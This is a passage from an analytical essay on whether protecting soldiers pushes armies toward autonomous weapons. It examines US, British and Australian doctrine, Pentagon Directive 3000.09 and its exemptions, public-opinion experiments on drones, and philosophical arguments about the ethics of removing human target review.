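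Casualty aversion can still contribute by making an army adopt autonomy earlier or more widely than it otherwise would. The evidence from Ukraine is consistent with this, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate because Russia had most of the same technical reasons to adopt autonomy and ended up with similar weapons. If casualty aversion were the main cause, the gap between the two armies should be large.

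The claim would be stronger if an army that faced heavy jamming, could afford the software and had soldiers to spare still required a person to choose every target. Russia met the first three conditions for much of the war.

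## What reasons do military documents give for greater autonomy?

In published strategies, concept notes and rules, armed forces usually justify greater autonomy by citing soldiers' lives, speed, numbers, cost and the loss of radio contact. These reasons can be sorted by whether they would still apply if every operator were already out of danger. For example, the need to react faster than the enemy would still apply, but the need to save a scout's life would not.

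### Plans for uncrewed forces

In 2009 the US Air Force published a plan for its uncrewed aircraft up to 2047. Its planners expected computers to react to events in tiny fractions of a second, while people would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they would monitor certain decisions. They also wanted one pilot to control several aircraft. They wrote that political and military leaders would have to resolve the legal and ethical questions before a machine could make lethal decisions. These aircraft already had no crew aboard, so crew safety cannot explain the move to greater autonomy, just as it cannot explain the change from the Reaper to the Harpy.

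US Army leaders give a different reason, which is to protect soldiers. An advancing unit often finds the enemy because the enemy has started shooting at its leading soldiers. General James Rainey, who led Army Futures Command until 2025, argued that the Army should stop losing soldiers in this first contact and send machines ahead instead. He still wanted people to make the decisions that involve values. The Army's 2017 strategy for robots also listed protecting the force among its aims and committed the Army to keeping people in or on the loop.

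General Rainey's argument is a very direct statement of casualty aversion, and it leaves the decision to fire with a person. Poor radio contact on the ground may still make the Army want robots that drive themselves, but a robot can do that without choosing whom to shoot.

Britain's 2018 note on human-machine teams, from the defence ministry's in-house think tank, argues that machines could do dangerous jobs, add numbers to small armed forces, and process information faster than staff officers can. The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 put more weight on winning. It called for an army ten times more lethal, with a mix of 20 percent crewed vehicles, 40 percent reusable drones controlled from those vehicles, and 40 percent shells, missiles and single-use drones. It also called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would connect sensors to weapons and speed up the choice of how to attack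 a target.

The crewed vehicles in this mix would stay further from the enemy, so the plan should save lives, though the main argument for it was lethality. The targeting web is a greater concern for human control because it puts people under pressure to decide quickly. Since 2022, British policy has rejected weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one.

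The Australian Army's 2018 strategy for robotic and autonomous systems listed five aims: lightening soldiers' physical and mental load, improving decisions, generating mass, protecting the force, and increasing efficiency. Australia has a small army and a large territory, so it would have reason to want more machines even if it expected few casualties. In a 2019 paper for United Nations talks, Australia said that people exercise control throughout a weapon's life, through design, testing, legal review, training and orders, and not only when it is fired. An army could apply all of these controls and still let a weapon select its own targets.

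### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Directive 3000.09 is better evidence than a strategy because Pentagon officials have to follow it when they develop and field weapons. According to Scharre (2023), the January 2023 version was the first major update since 2012, when Scharre led the group that drafted the original.

Under both versions, engineers must design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise this judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon, and no one has to approve each target. The appropriate level can differ from one weapon to another. A weapon like the Harpy could arguably comply if the commander knew the search area well.

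The Department of Defense also requires that a weapon finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls, see its current state, and switch its functions on and off. These rules cover much of what Article 36 calls for on understanding and the power to intervene, but they don't require the timely human judgment about each attack that it also calls for.

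An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. The officials check that the weapon allows for human judgment and has passed a legal review, and that its designers have considered the risk to people and objects that are not targets.

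A remote-controlled drone needs the same review if engineers add software that lets it choose its own targets. Commanders also need specific approval before they use a weapon in a way that would have required that review. An American commander therefore cannot, at least on paper, remove the human decision simply by changing orders.

### Who can skip the review

Semi-autonomous weapons, including most drones with last-stage autonomy, do not need the senior review, and neither do autonomous weapons that jam or otherwise disrupt equipment without lethal force. Both kinds still need ordinary approval, testing and a legal review.

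The exemption that bears most on casualty aversion covers supervised automatic defences, such as Phalanx. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 text, a weapon qualified if an operator could stop it, it could not select people as targets, and it defended a base or vehicle with people in it. The attack also had to be either one that required an immediate response or a saturation attack, in which the enemy fires so many weapons at once that the defenders cannot deal with them individually.

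The exemption ties soldiers' lives to removing a person from the decision more clearly than any of the strategies does. But it applied only when people were in danger and an attack put the defenders under extreme pressure. A general who wanted an autonomous drone to hunt enemy soldiers could not have skipped the review by arguing that it would save American lives. The exemption therefore supports the third link in the claim, that casualty aversion favours autonomy over remote control, only for a narrow kind of defence.

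The Pentagon widened the exemption in 2023. The defensive weapon no longer has to be on the vehicle or at the base that it protects, so a launcher on one ship can defend another over a network. Supervised weapons can also skip the review when they defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The exemption for crewed vehicles covers only local defence against urgent or saturation attacks, but the new one has no such limits. Read literally, the policy gives officials more freedom to use these weapons to protect uncrewed vehicles than crewed ones.

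The targets must still be "materiel", meaning military equipment, but they do not have to be uncrewed, so a patrol boat with sailors inside qualifies. The drafters may have been thinking of a drone ship that has to shoot down an incoming missile, where a supervisor has no more time to react than on a destroyer. That is a sensible reason for automatic fire, but it protects a ship with no crew aboard. Casualty aversion may have made the exemption acceptable in 2012, and the Pentagon then extended it to cases where no American would die.

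### A stricter or a looser directive?

Views of lost radio contact also changed. In 2012 the Pentagon treated it as a danger and required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft and vehicles be unable to select new targets by themselves if communications failed. In Ukraine, jamming later became the main reason to let software finish an attack.

The 2023 text has no equivalent rule, but the practical difference is probably smaller than it appears. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, so it no longer counts as semi-autonomous and needs the senior review. The 2012 text did not ban such a drone outright either, because senior officials could have approved a weapon that fell outside the standard categories.

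Other changes made the directive stricter. The 2012 text limited how long an attack could take, and the 2023 text also limits the area it can cover. This matters for weapons that search for targets, such as the sensor-fused shells that Article 36 discussed. The Pentagon also defined "specific target group", the term used to determine whether an operator has chosen the target. The definition includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but excludes a model of tank as a whole. A drone launched to attack any vehicle of a given type therefore does not count as semi-autonomous.

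Observers disagreed about the update's effect. Garamone (2023) wrote in an official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the directive's core had not changed, and attributed the update to advances in technology, reorganisation of the department and a different security environment. Klare (2023) wrote in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the new version appeared designed to ease autonomous weapons into the arsenal. Breaking Defense reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 without any major new limits, and that a flowchart and a new working group would make the process easier to follow.

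These readings are compatible. A company that knows which officials must approve its weapon, and what they will check, can plan to get it approved. A clearer review process can therefore lead to more autonomous weapons even if each review is as careful as before.

### Waivers and the 2026 rewrite

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, this waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause dropped that exception, although another part of the directive still requires legal reviews of all these weapons. The 2012 text listed three officials who could ask for a waiver, joined by "and", while the 2023 text lists four joined by "or", which suggests that one of them is enough.

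Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which ran the drone campaign in Pakistan. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that would write notification requirements for waivers into federal law. No waiver seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026.

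Rewriting the Pentagon's rules may change more than any waiver would. In June the president ordered an update, due by September 3, 2026. The order also requires a yearly review, explicitly to keep up with fast-moving technology, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to its rules.

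CSIS wants the new definition to cover software as well as drones. It argues that a program that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is effectively a weapon, regardless of what carries the explosive. Under the current definitions, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator retains the decision to select targets, even when software finds, identifies and ranks them. A weapon could therefore count as semi-autonomous even if its operator accepts the top suggestion every time and contributes very little.

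The Pentagon has also been trying to remove its suppliers' restrictions. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a new policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against the American AI company Anthropic after it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons.

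Soldiers' safety can also be an argument for keeping human control. Senator Gallego's office says he asked the defence secretary how the updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He also asked whether enemies might cause an accident so that allies would stop hosting American forces. The first risk is real, since the Patriot system killed three airmen in 2003. A commander who is very anxious to avoid casualties may trust an automatic weapon less when friendly troops are nearby.

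### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In recent American plans, the reasons officials give are mostly speed, cost and competition. In April 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Army to put uncrewed systems in every division by the end of 2026. The order's stated reasons include cutting waste, buying weapons more efficiently and restoring deterrence (Department of Defense, 2025). Fox News reported that the Army was also to reduce its crewed attack helicopter units in favour of inexpensive drone swarms. That change would take pilots out of danger, but the word "inexpensive" suggests that the priority is cost.

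The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda on AI on January 9, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Emil Michael, the official in charge of technology, explained the strategy with the slogan "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Breaking Defense reported that one project, Agent Network, will develop software to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it, so this support extends to the decision to fire, even if a person formally makes it.

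In the summer of 2026 Hegseth put most drone programmes under a single manager to keep pace with adversaries' drones, according to Breaking Defense (2026). On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He said technology was advancing faster than the Pentagon could buy it (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

Hegseth drew his main lesson from Ukraine. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), he told the audience that no single type of drone wins wars and that an army needs a system built to adapt. The command would bring buyers, engineers and troops together to change designs quickly. He did not draw the lesson that Ukraine's own forces stress most, that machines should replace soldiers in direct combat.

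The team preparing the command is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which outnumbered English longbowmen helped defeat the French. A November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the target date for the command to begin operating. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the command's approved mission to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", adapt, and deliver lasting combat power while "winning the cost exchange".

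Winning the cost exchange means making the enemy spend more than you do. If a $35,000 drone forces the enemy to fire a $4 million missile, the enemy spends more than 100 times as much, even if the missile hits the drone. This works only if the drone is cheap enough to lose in large numbers. Using drones in such numbers could in turn create demand for autonomy, as in China.

The mission statement mentions neither soldiers' lives nor who will decide to fire. The command's name refers to autonomy and its mission to uncrewed weapons, which conflates the two things that matter most for human control. The mission statement is consistent with an arsenal made up mostly of remote-controlled drones or one with hardly any.

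Hegseth does appeal to protection in a different memo. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on November 5 he told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The approvals mostly concern buying and fielding weapons rather than firing them, and legal reviews continue. But officials who delay an approval must now account for the danger of waiting, while the memo seems to put less emphasis on the danger of approving a weapon too soon. The wish to protect bases can therefore weaken human oversight well before anyone uses the weapon.

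### Reading motives from documents

This table sorts the main documents by whether their reasons concern the danger to soldiers or the decision to fire.

| Document | Main reasons | Human role | Danger or decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force plan, 2009 | Speed, fewer pilots | On the loop for some decisions | Decision |
| US Army strategy, 2017, and Rainey | Soldiers' lives | In or on the loop | Danger |
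| British note, 2018 | Soldiers' lives, numbers, speed | Control over weapons | Both |
| Australian Army strategy, 2018 | Soldiers' lives, numbers, efficiency | Control throughout a weapon's life | Mostly danger |
| British review, 2025 | Lethality, numbers, speed | "Context-appropriate" under 2022 policy | Mostly decision |
| Directive 3000.09, defensive exemption | Soldiers' lives and speed; equipment since 2023 | Supervision | Both |
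| Autonomous Warfare Command memo, 2026 | Numbers, cost, adaptation | Not in the mission statement | Neither directly |

When officials mention soldiers' lives, they are usually arguing for sending a machine somewhere dangerous. They usually justify leaving fewer decisions to people by citing speed or a shortage of operators. The two arguments overlap mainly in the defensive exemption. This pattern fits the American drone wars and Ukraine, but a small selection of documents from three democracies cannot show how common it is.

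Officials also choose the reasons they publish partly to win support. Few voters would object to saving soldiers, so it is a little surprising that this goal is missing from the new command's mission. But the memo went to senior officials and commanders, who may consider the point too obvious to repeat. Hegseth also needs legislation and money from Congress, which gives him a reason to stress cost. General Rainey's audiences included soldiers and their families, so he had more reason to talk about casualties.

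Rules are more reliable evidence than speeches because they determine which weapons get an easier review. The 2012 exemption shows that the Pentagon was willing to relax its review to protect crews under fast attack, and the 2023 version shows that it would also do so to protect machines. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to share which weapons had gone through the review or would. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether reviewers have rejected any weapon, or how many programmes have avoided review through an exemption.

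Internal records of a difficult choice would be much better evidence. Suppose officials compared a remote-controlled drone with an autonomous one that cost more and hit no more targets but let its crew stay further from the front. If they bought the autonomous drone, casualty aversion would be the obvious explanation, but it would not be if that drone were cheaper and left its crew in just as much danger.

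## Would voters accept weapons without human control to save soldiers?

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about letting machines choose whom to kill. She reported on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, that 55 percent opposed the idea, including nearly 40 percent who strongly opposed it. Twenty-six percent favoured it and 18 percent were unsure. In response to a second question, 53 percent supported a new campaign to ban such weapons.

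Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Among the roughly half of these explanations she had sorted when she published, supporters' most common reason was protecting troops. This is direct evidence that casualty aversion makes some voters more willing to accept autonomous weapons. But only about a quarter of respondents supported the weapons at all, so the group that did so to protect troops must have been smaller.

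It is also unclear what these supporters were comparing the weapons with. Carpenter wanted people to think about future autonomous weapons rather than existing drones, and she didn't offer remote control as an alternative. Someone who wrote that robots would keep American troops safe may have been imagining a robot replacing an infantryman, but a remote-controlled robot would protect him just as well. To learn what would lead voters to give up human control, a researcher has to make them choose between an autonomous weapon and a remote-controlled one.

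In Carpenter's survey, disapproval was highest among the people these weapons would supposedly protect, at 73 percent of active-duty personnel, compared with 63 percent of veterans. However, the 73 percent probably comes from very few people, because only about one American adult in 200 is on active duty, and a representative sample of 1,000 would include five or six of them. It would include around 90 veterans, which gives a margin of error of about ten points, so the eight-point difference between veterans and the general public could be chance.

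### Telling people that troops will be safer

Michael Horowitz repeated a version of Carpenter's question and added an experiment. Some respondents answered without any extra information. Others first read about protecting American troops or about how well the weapons worked. Some of these read that autonomous weapons were more effective than other weapons, and some that they were no more effective. Horowitz (2016) reports in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Lushenko (2026) writes in *AI, trust, and the war room* that competition with other countries and the protection of soldiers both increased support.

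Carpenter objected in another post on Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had prompted people to think only about usefulness. His respondents read about possible benefits, but not about civilian deaths, malfunctions or the danger that wars would become easier to start. She preferred the answers of those who had read nothing extra, of whom 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. She added that 50 percent stayed strongly opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. If these figures are comparable, Horowitz's prompts persuaded undecided people but hardly any opponents.

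Part of their disagreement was about law. Human Rights Watch had argued for a ban by citing the Martens clause, which appeals to "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific law of war applies. Carpenter thought conscience meant what people believe is right, and that researchers can't measure this by telling people how useful a weapon would be. She compared this to polls about torture. When pollsters assume torture works, some people become more willing to support it, but that doesn't show they have no moral objection.

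Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He left out weapons that were worse than the alternatives because Carpenter had already found that most people opposed autonomous weapons, and he wanted to know how firm their opposition was. If the prospect of saving American troops had not reduced it, that would have been strong evidence of a deep objection.

Carpenter is probably right that we can learn little about conscience from the experiment. But a government that wants to field autonomous weapons will talk about soldiers' lives and leave the drawbacks to its critics, so Horowitz's prompts resemble one side of a real political debate reasonably well. His experiment is less helpful for separating autonomy from remote control, because respondents compared autonomous weapons with "other weapons", which could mean anything from infantry to a Reaper drone.

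In Ipsos's 2018 poll, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, interviewers explained that people select the targets of existing drones, while autonomous weapons would select their own. Across all the countries, 61 percent opposed the new weapons and 22 percent favoured them. Americans opposed them by 52 to 24 percent, while Israelis split evenly at 41 percent each. Israel is a democracy with conscription and frequent wars, so its result might reflect a stronger wish to protect soldiers. But Indians were even more favourable, by 50 to 37 percent, and India's army consists of volunteers. Ipsos didn't ask people to choose between the two kinds of weapon.

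### A pilot or a program

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) did offer that choice. In June 2022 they recruited 999 American adults online, with quotas for gender and party. Each person read that their country had joined a United Nations force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force had learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander could attack with either of two drones. A human pilot would choose the first drone's target, while a computer program would choose the second's, with no further human input after activation.

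Respondents also read that a strike from a distance would keep UN troops safe but might kill civilians if the attackers mistook them for insurgents. The two drones protected soldiers equally, so protecting soldiers was not a reason to choose the autonomous one.

The researchers randomly varied what people read about mistakes. A control group read nothing about them. A second group read that data from earlier operations showed the same risk of misidentifying civilians for both drones. The third group read that the risk was somewhat higher for the piloted drone, and the fourth read that it was much higher. A fifth group read that the risks were equal and that the army would hold its officers accountable for unlawful deaths.

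In the control group, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone. Rosendorf and his co-authors report the other differences as odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone are the share who chose it divided by the share who didn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

For the control group, this is 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.075. The odds were 2.01 times as high in the equal-risk group, which makes them about 0.15 and implies a share of 0.15 / 1.15, or 13 percent. Repeating the calculation for the other groups gives these approximate figures:

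| What respondents read about mistakes | Odds compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Equal risk | 2.01 times | about 13% |
| Piloted drone somewhat riskier | 10.24 times | about 61% |
| Piloted drone much riskier | 1.24 times (not statistically significant) | about 66% |

When a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one both protect soldiers and make equally many mistakes, roughly seven in eight people want the human pilot. This is the best available evidence that voters don't demand autonomy once remote control has removed the danger to troops. The same evidence shows that many will give up human control quite readily if doing so kills fewer civilians by mistake.

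Much of the initial resistance seems to come from doubts about accuracy. In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the control group's story and, on average, estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. But people who thought the two drones equally risky still tended to prefer the pilot, and about a third of the main experiment's last group chose the pilot even after reading that the pilot was much more likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. One respondent in the control group wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

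Rosendorf and his co-authors found less support for two other objections that campaigners often raise. Promising to hold officers accountable made no significant difference, although most people in another survey of 1,037 Americans thought it would be harder to hold someone responsible for civilians killed by an autonomous drone. In that survey, 41 percent thought it less ethical for a computer program than for a human pilot to kill someone, but 71 percent saw no difference in human dignity. People who worried more about dignity were somewhat less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many seemed to set this worry aside when the drone was more accurate.

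Respondents in the experiment learned the error rates from what sounded like reliable records. Feaver and Gelpi's questions about acceptable deaths had a similar weakness, because they assumed that the mission would succeed. In a real war, a government might claim that its drone makes fewer mistakes than a pilot, and voters would have to decide whether to believe it. Official accounts can be very wrong at first, as they were after the Kabul strike in 2021. Psychological research also suggests that people forgive a human's mistake more easily than a machine's, so one widely reported error could undo much of the support.

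Both options in the experiment also involved bombing a suspected camp. Choosing between the autonomous drone and the pilot for that attack is different from deciding whether the country should build such drones or ban them.

### Moral objections

People who oppose autonomous weapons can respond very differently to a promise that the weapons will save lives. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) classify people by whether their views are a matter of moral conviction and by whether they care about what the weapons inherently are or what the weapons do. The combinations give four kinds of reasoning, which their 2020 draft calls moral instinct, moral outcome, operational outcome and technology scepticism.

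Someone with a moral instinct against autonomous weapons thinks it is wrong for a machine to kill a person, however well it performs. Someone concerned with moral outcomes might accept the machine if it spared civilians, and someone concerned with operational outcomes might accept it if it won battles. A technology sceptic distrusts such machines. The argument that these weapons save soldiers' lives should work best on people who judge them by results, whether or not they see the issue in moral terms.

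Horowitz and Maxey tested their categories in two national surveys of Americans. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had various reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, particularly the protection of civilians. These findings fit the drone experiment well but are in slight tension with the claim about casualty aversion, which implies that soldiers' lives should matter most.

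Americans don't seem to be unusual in this respect. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and that the kind of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

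If casualty aversion made people in democracies want autonomous weapons, support for them would probably be higher in the three democracies than in China. The results are only weak evidence against this idea, because people in China may answer questions about military policy less freely and the researchers didn't vary the danger to soldiers.

### Nine countries in 2026

Most of these studies were done before the war in Ukraine made attack drones familiar and before hundreds of millions of people began using AI chatbots. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses a more recent survey, which Ipsos conducted in January 2026 with 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

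Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three uses didn't involve killing, such as finding safe evacuation routes. Two helped people to choose targets or ways of attacking. In the last, an AI-controlled defence system "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". This was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

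An average near the middle of the scale looks much more favourable than the 7 percent who chose the autonomous drone, partly because Jungherr and his co-authors asked people to judge each system by itself. Someone can find an autonomous weapon tolerable and still prefer one with a pilot. The researchers also called the system defensive, which makes it more like Phalanx and similar weapons that have caused little controversy. Respondents would probably have given lower ratings to an autonomous drone that hunted people.

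Respondents who scored one point higher on a seven-point measure of how much they thought AI benefits society rated their support for the six military uses 0.45 points higher on average. Those who scored one point higher on a measure of hawkishness (willingness to use military force) rated it 0.17 points higher. Believing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions had almost no relationship with overall support.

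That belief did matter for the system that kills without human intervention. On a standardised scale, which allows comparisons between attitudes, its effect was −0.17, while the effect of seeing AI as beneficial was 0.74, more than four times as large. People who like AI in civilian life may therefore be easier to persuade to accept such weapons than arguments about the ethics of killing would suggest. But these are correlations from a single survey, so they don't show that using a helpful chatbot makes someone more willing to let a drone choose its targets.

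Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. One possible explanation is that they regard AI as powerful and fear that an enemy will get it first. That motive is close to Horowitz's earlier finding about competition and is unrelated to saving soldiers.

Only about 5 percent of the variation in overall support was between countries rather than among people within them. Support was relatively high in China and also in Taiwan, a democracy that fears a Chinese invasion. The sample included only one autocracy, so nobody can estimate the effect of democracy from it, but the difference between regime types can't be very large compared with the disagreements among citizens of the same country.

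### What soldiers think

Officers have more influence than most voters over how an army uses a weapon, and they understand better what it might do to their own troops. In October 2023, Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed senior officers studying there and at the Naval War College. He asked them to imagine the Army adopting a new AI technology in a large war against a strong enemy, and to rate their trust in nine versions of it.

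The versions differed at random in nine ways, including their purpose, their precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and how many friendly troops the technology saved. Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. Because the features vary independently, they can compare the average rating of versions that saved many troops with that of versions that saved few, and do the same for human control. This lets them separate the two effects, which could be confused if every autonomous version also saved more soldiers.

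Lushenko found that officers trusted the technology more when it protected friendly forces, but also when people kept some control over it. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.59 with moderate precision and 0.70 with maximum precision. Officers trusted AI somewhat more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and international regulation also increased their trust.

These officers apparently want to save their soldiers and keep people in control. The experiment could in principle show how many lives would compensate for full autonomy, but only in its effect on officers' trust. Lushenko uses "trust" to mean a willingness to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. An officer might distrust an autonomous drone and still use it to rescue a trapped platoon.

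Concern for their own safety can also make soldiers want more human involvement in the use of weapons. Lushenko cites a 2019 study by Macdonald and Schneider, who found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire, even though crewed aircraft put a pilot at risk. This matches interviews in which Marines told the same researchers that they distrusted drones.

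Younger soldiers may have grown up trusting computers more. Samotin (2026) reports an experiment that compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with civilians of similar backgrounds to measure automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a computer's recommendations. This habit contributed to the Patriot accidents in 2003. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that training can make cadets more appropriately sceptical. But the experiment tested how cadets use AI advice, and a cadet who checks that advice carefully may still support autonomous weapons.

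### An experiment nobody seems to have run

The public would accept some autonomous weapons but isn't demanding them. Most people prefer a human to make the decision when remote control protects soldiers equally well, and they are fairly comfortable with a system described as defensive. This preference for human control is only a weak restraint on governments, because a credible promise to kill fewer civilians could overcome it. Voters know little about the subject, as Horowitz points out, so many would probably take their view from politicians they already support. A president who expects voters to punish every military death might therefore choose autonomous weapons without any public demand for them, and meet little resistance.

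None of these surveys covers the hardest case, in which keeping a person in control means more soldiers die. Rosendorf and his co-authors kept soldiers equally safe with both drones. Horowitz told people that autonomous weapons would protect troops, but he didn't make remote control the alternative. Lushenko varied both soldiers' safety and human control, but asked about trust. He has since described another experiment, in Lushenko (2025), *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, which varies whether an operator or a machine makes the decision and compares Americans with Israelis. That experiment is about how words and pictures dehumanise the target, and it doesn't consider the danger to the attackers.

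The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Respondents would choose between two plans to destroy the same 3,000 enemy positions and vehicles. In plan A, operators choose every target by remote control but must work near the front, and a stated number of them will die. In plan B, the operators launch their drones and leave, the drones choose their own targets, and no operators die. Both plans would succeed equally often and kill the same number of civilians. Researchers would randomly set the number of operator deaths in plan A at 0, 1, 10 or 100.

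The drone experiment suggests that about 13 percent would choose plan B if plan A caused no deaths. The most important result would be how many choose plan B when one operator dies in plan A, because full autonomy saved just one more soldier in the invented example based on Ukraine. If most people switched to plan B to save that one life, casualty aversion would be a serious threat to human control even in armies that have already moved their soldiers out of most of the danger. If most people still chose plan A when it caused 100 deaths, it would be hard to blame voters for the loss of control.

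A more realistic choice would include a third plan, in which the army spends more on satellite links or longer cables so that operators can work from a safer place and still choose the targets. Many people would presumably prefer this plan if they knew about it, and a government that offered only plans A and B would make autonomy look more necessary than it is.

Researchers should also run the experiment outside the United States. Jungherr and his co-authors didn't include Ukraine or Russia, where the families of drone operators have a direct interest in the answer and might choose plan B to protect a relative.

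## Does protecting soldiers justify weaker human review of targets?

Even if voters would accept a weapon that saves soldiers, using it might still be wrong. In a 2010 paper on drones, the philosopher Bradley Strawser made a moral case for sparing soldiers based on the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. Under this principle, someone who orders a soldier to achieve a good goal must not expose that soldier to potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps to achieve the goal "in some way that cannot be gained via less risky means". It applies only if other things are equal and the safer method does not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse.

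If a Reaper drone can carry out a just mission as well as a jet can, an air force that sends the jet risks a pilot's life needlessly. Strawser therefore thinks armed forces have a duty to use drones in a just war.

Strawser does not extend this duty to autonomous weapons. He defends only drones with a person in or on the loop and recommends that Western countries ban the rest, according to a blog post, *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024). "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible," he says in UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*.

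*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) extends Strawser's principle to defend weapons that select their own targets. The argument doesn't work for a Reaper, whose crew is already safe. It might work for a Ukrainian pilot within range of Russian artillery, but the gain is probably small. In the invented example based on Ukraine, full autonomy saved one more soldier over 4,000 sorties. If the autonomous drones also killed one more civilian by mistake over those sorties, the gain would disappear, assuming that the two lives count equally. An army would struggle to rule out such a small increase in civilian deaths by testing.

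### A machine that can wait

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks autonomous weapons could eventually make fewer mistakes than soldiers. His paper *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* gives several reasons, and the most important here is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait to see what the man takes out, because if it is a gun, the army loses only a machine.

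Arkin adds that engineers can build robots without fear or anger, and without the human tendency to ignore evidence that contradicts expectations. He thinks this tendency contributed to the shooting down of the Iranian airliner in 1988. However, he wrote in 2013 that robots could outperform soldiers in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

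A remote-controlled robot can hold fire just as well, though, because there is nobody inside it to protect. Some of the other advantages Arkin describes don't require removing the human operator either, since software could point out contradictory evidence and leave the decision to the operator.

The robot may also be protecting someone else. The crews flying drones over Kabul in 2021 were safe, but they were worried about the troops at the airport. If a robot guarding a platoon waits too long to fire, soldiers may die, so their commander has a reason to program it to shoot early, which could make it as hasty as a frightened soldier.

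The philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, set out conditions that autonomous weapons would have to meet. They don't think it is enough for fewer people to die overall, and they borrow an example to explain why. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 of them will die on average. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 people die. Another policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million:

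19,000,000 / 19,000,000 + 1,000,000 / 100,000 = 1 + 10 = 11 deaths

The second policy saves nine more lives, but it exposes a million people to five times their original risk for the benefit of everyone else. Simpson and Müller think those people could reasonably object. An army that made enemy civilians less safe to save its own soldiers would be doing something similar, even if the total number of deaths fell.

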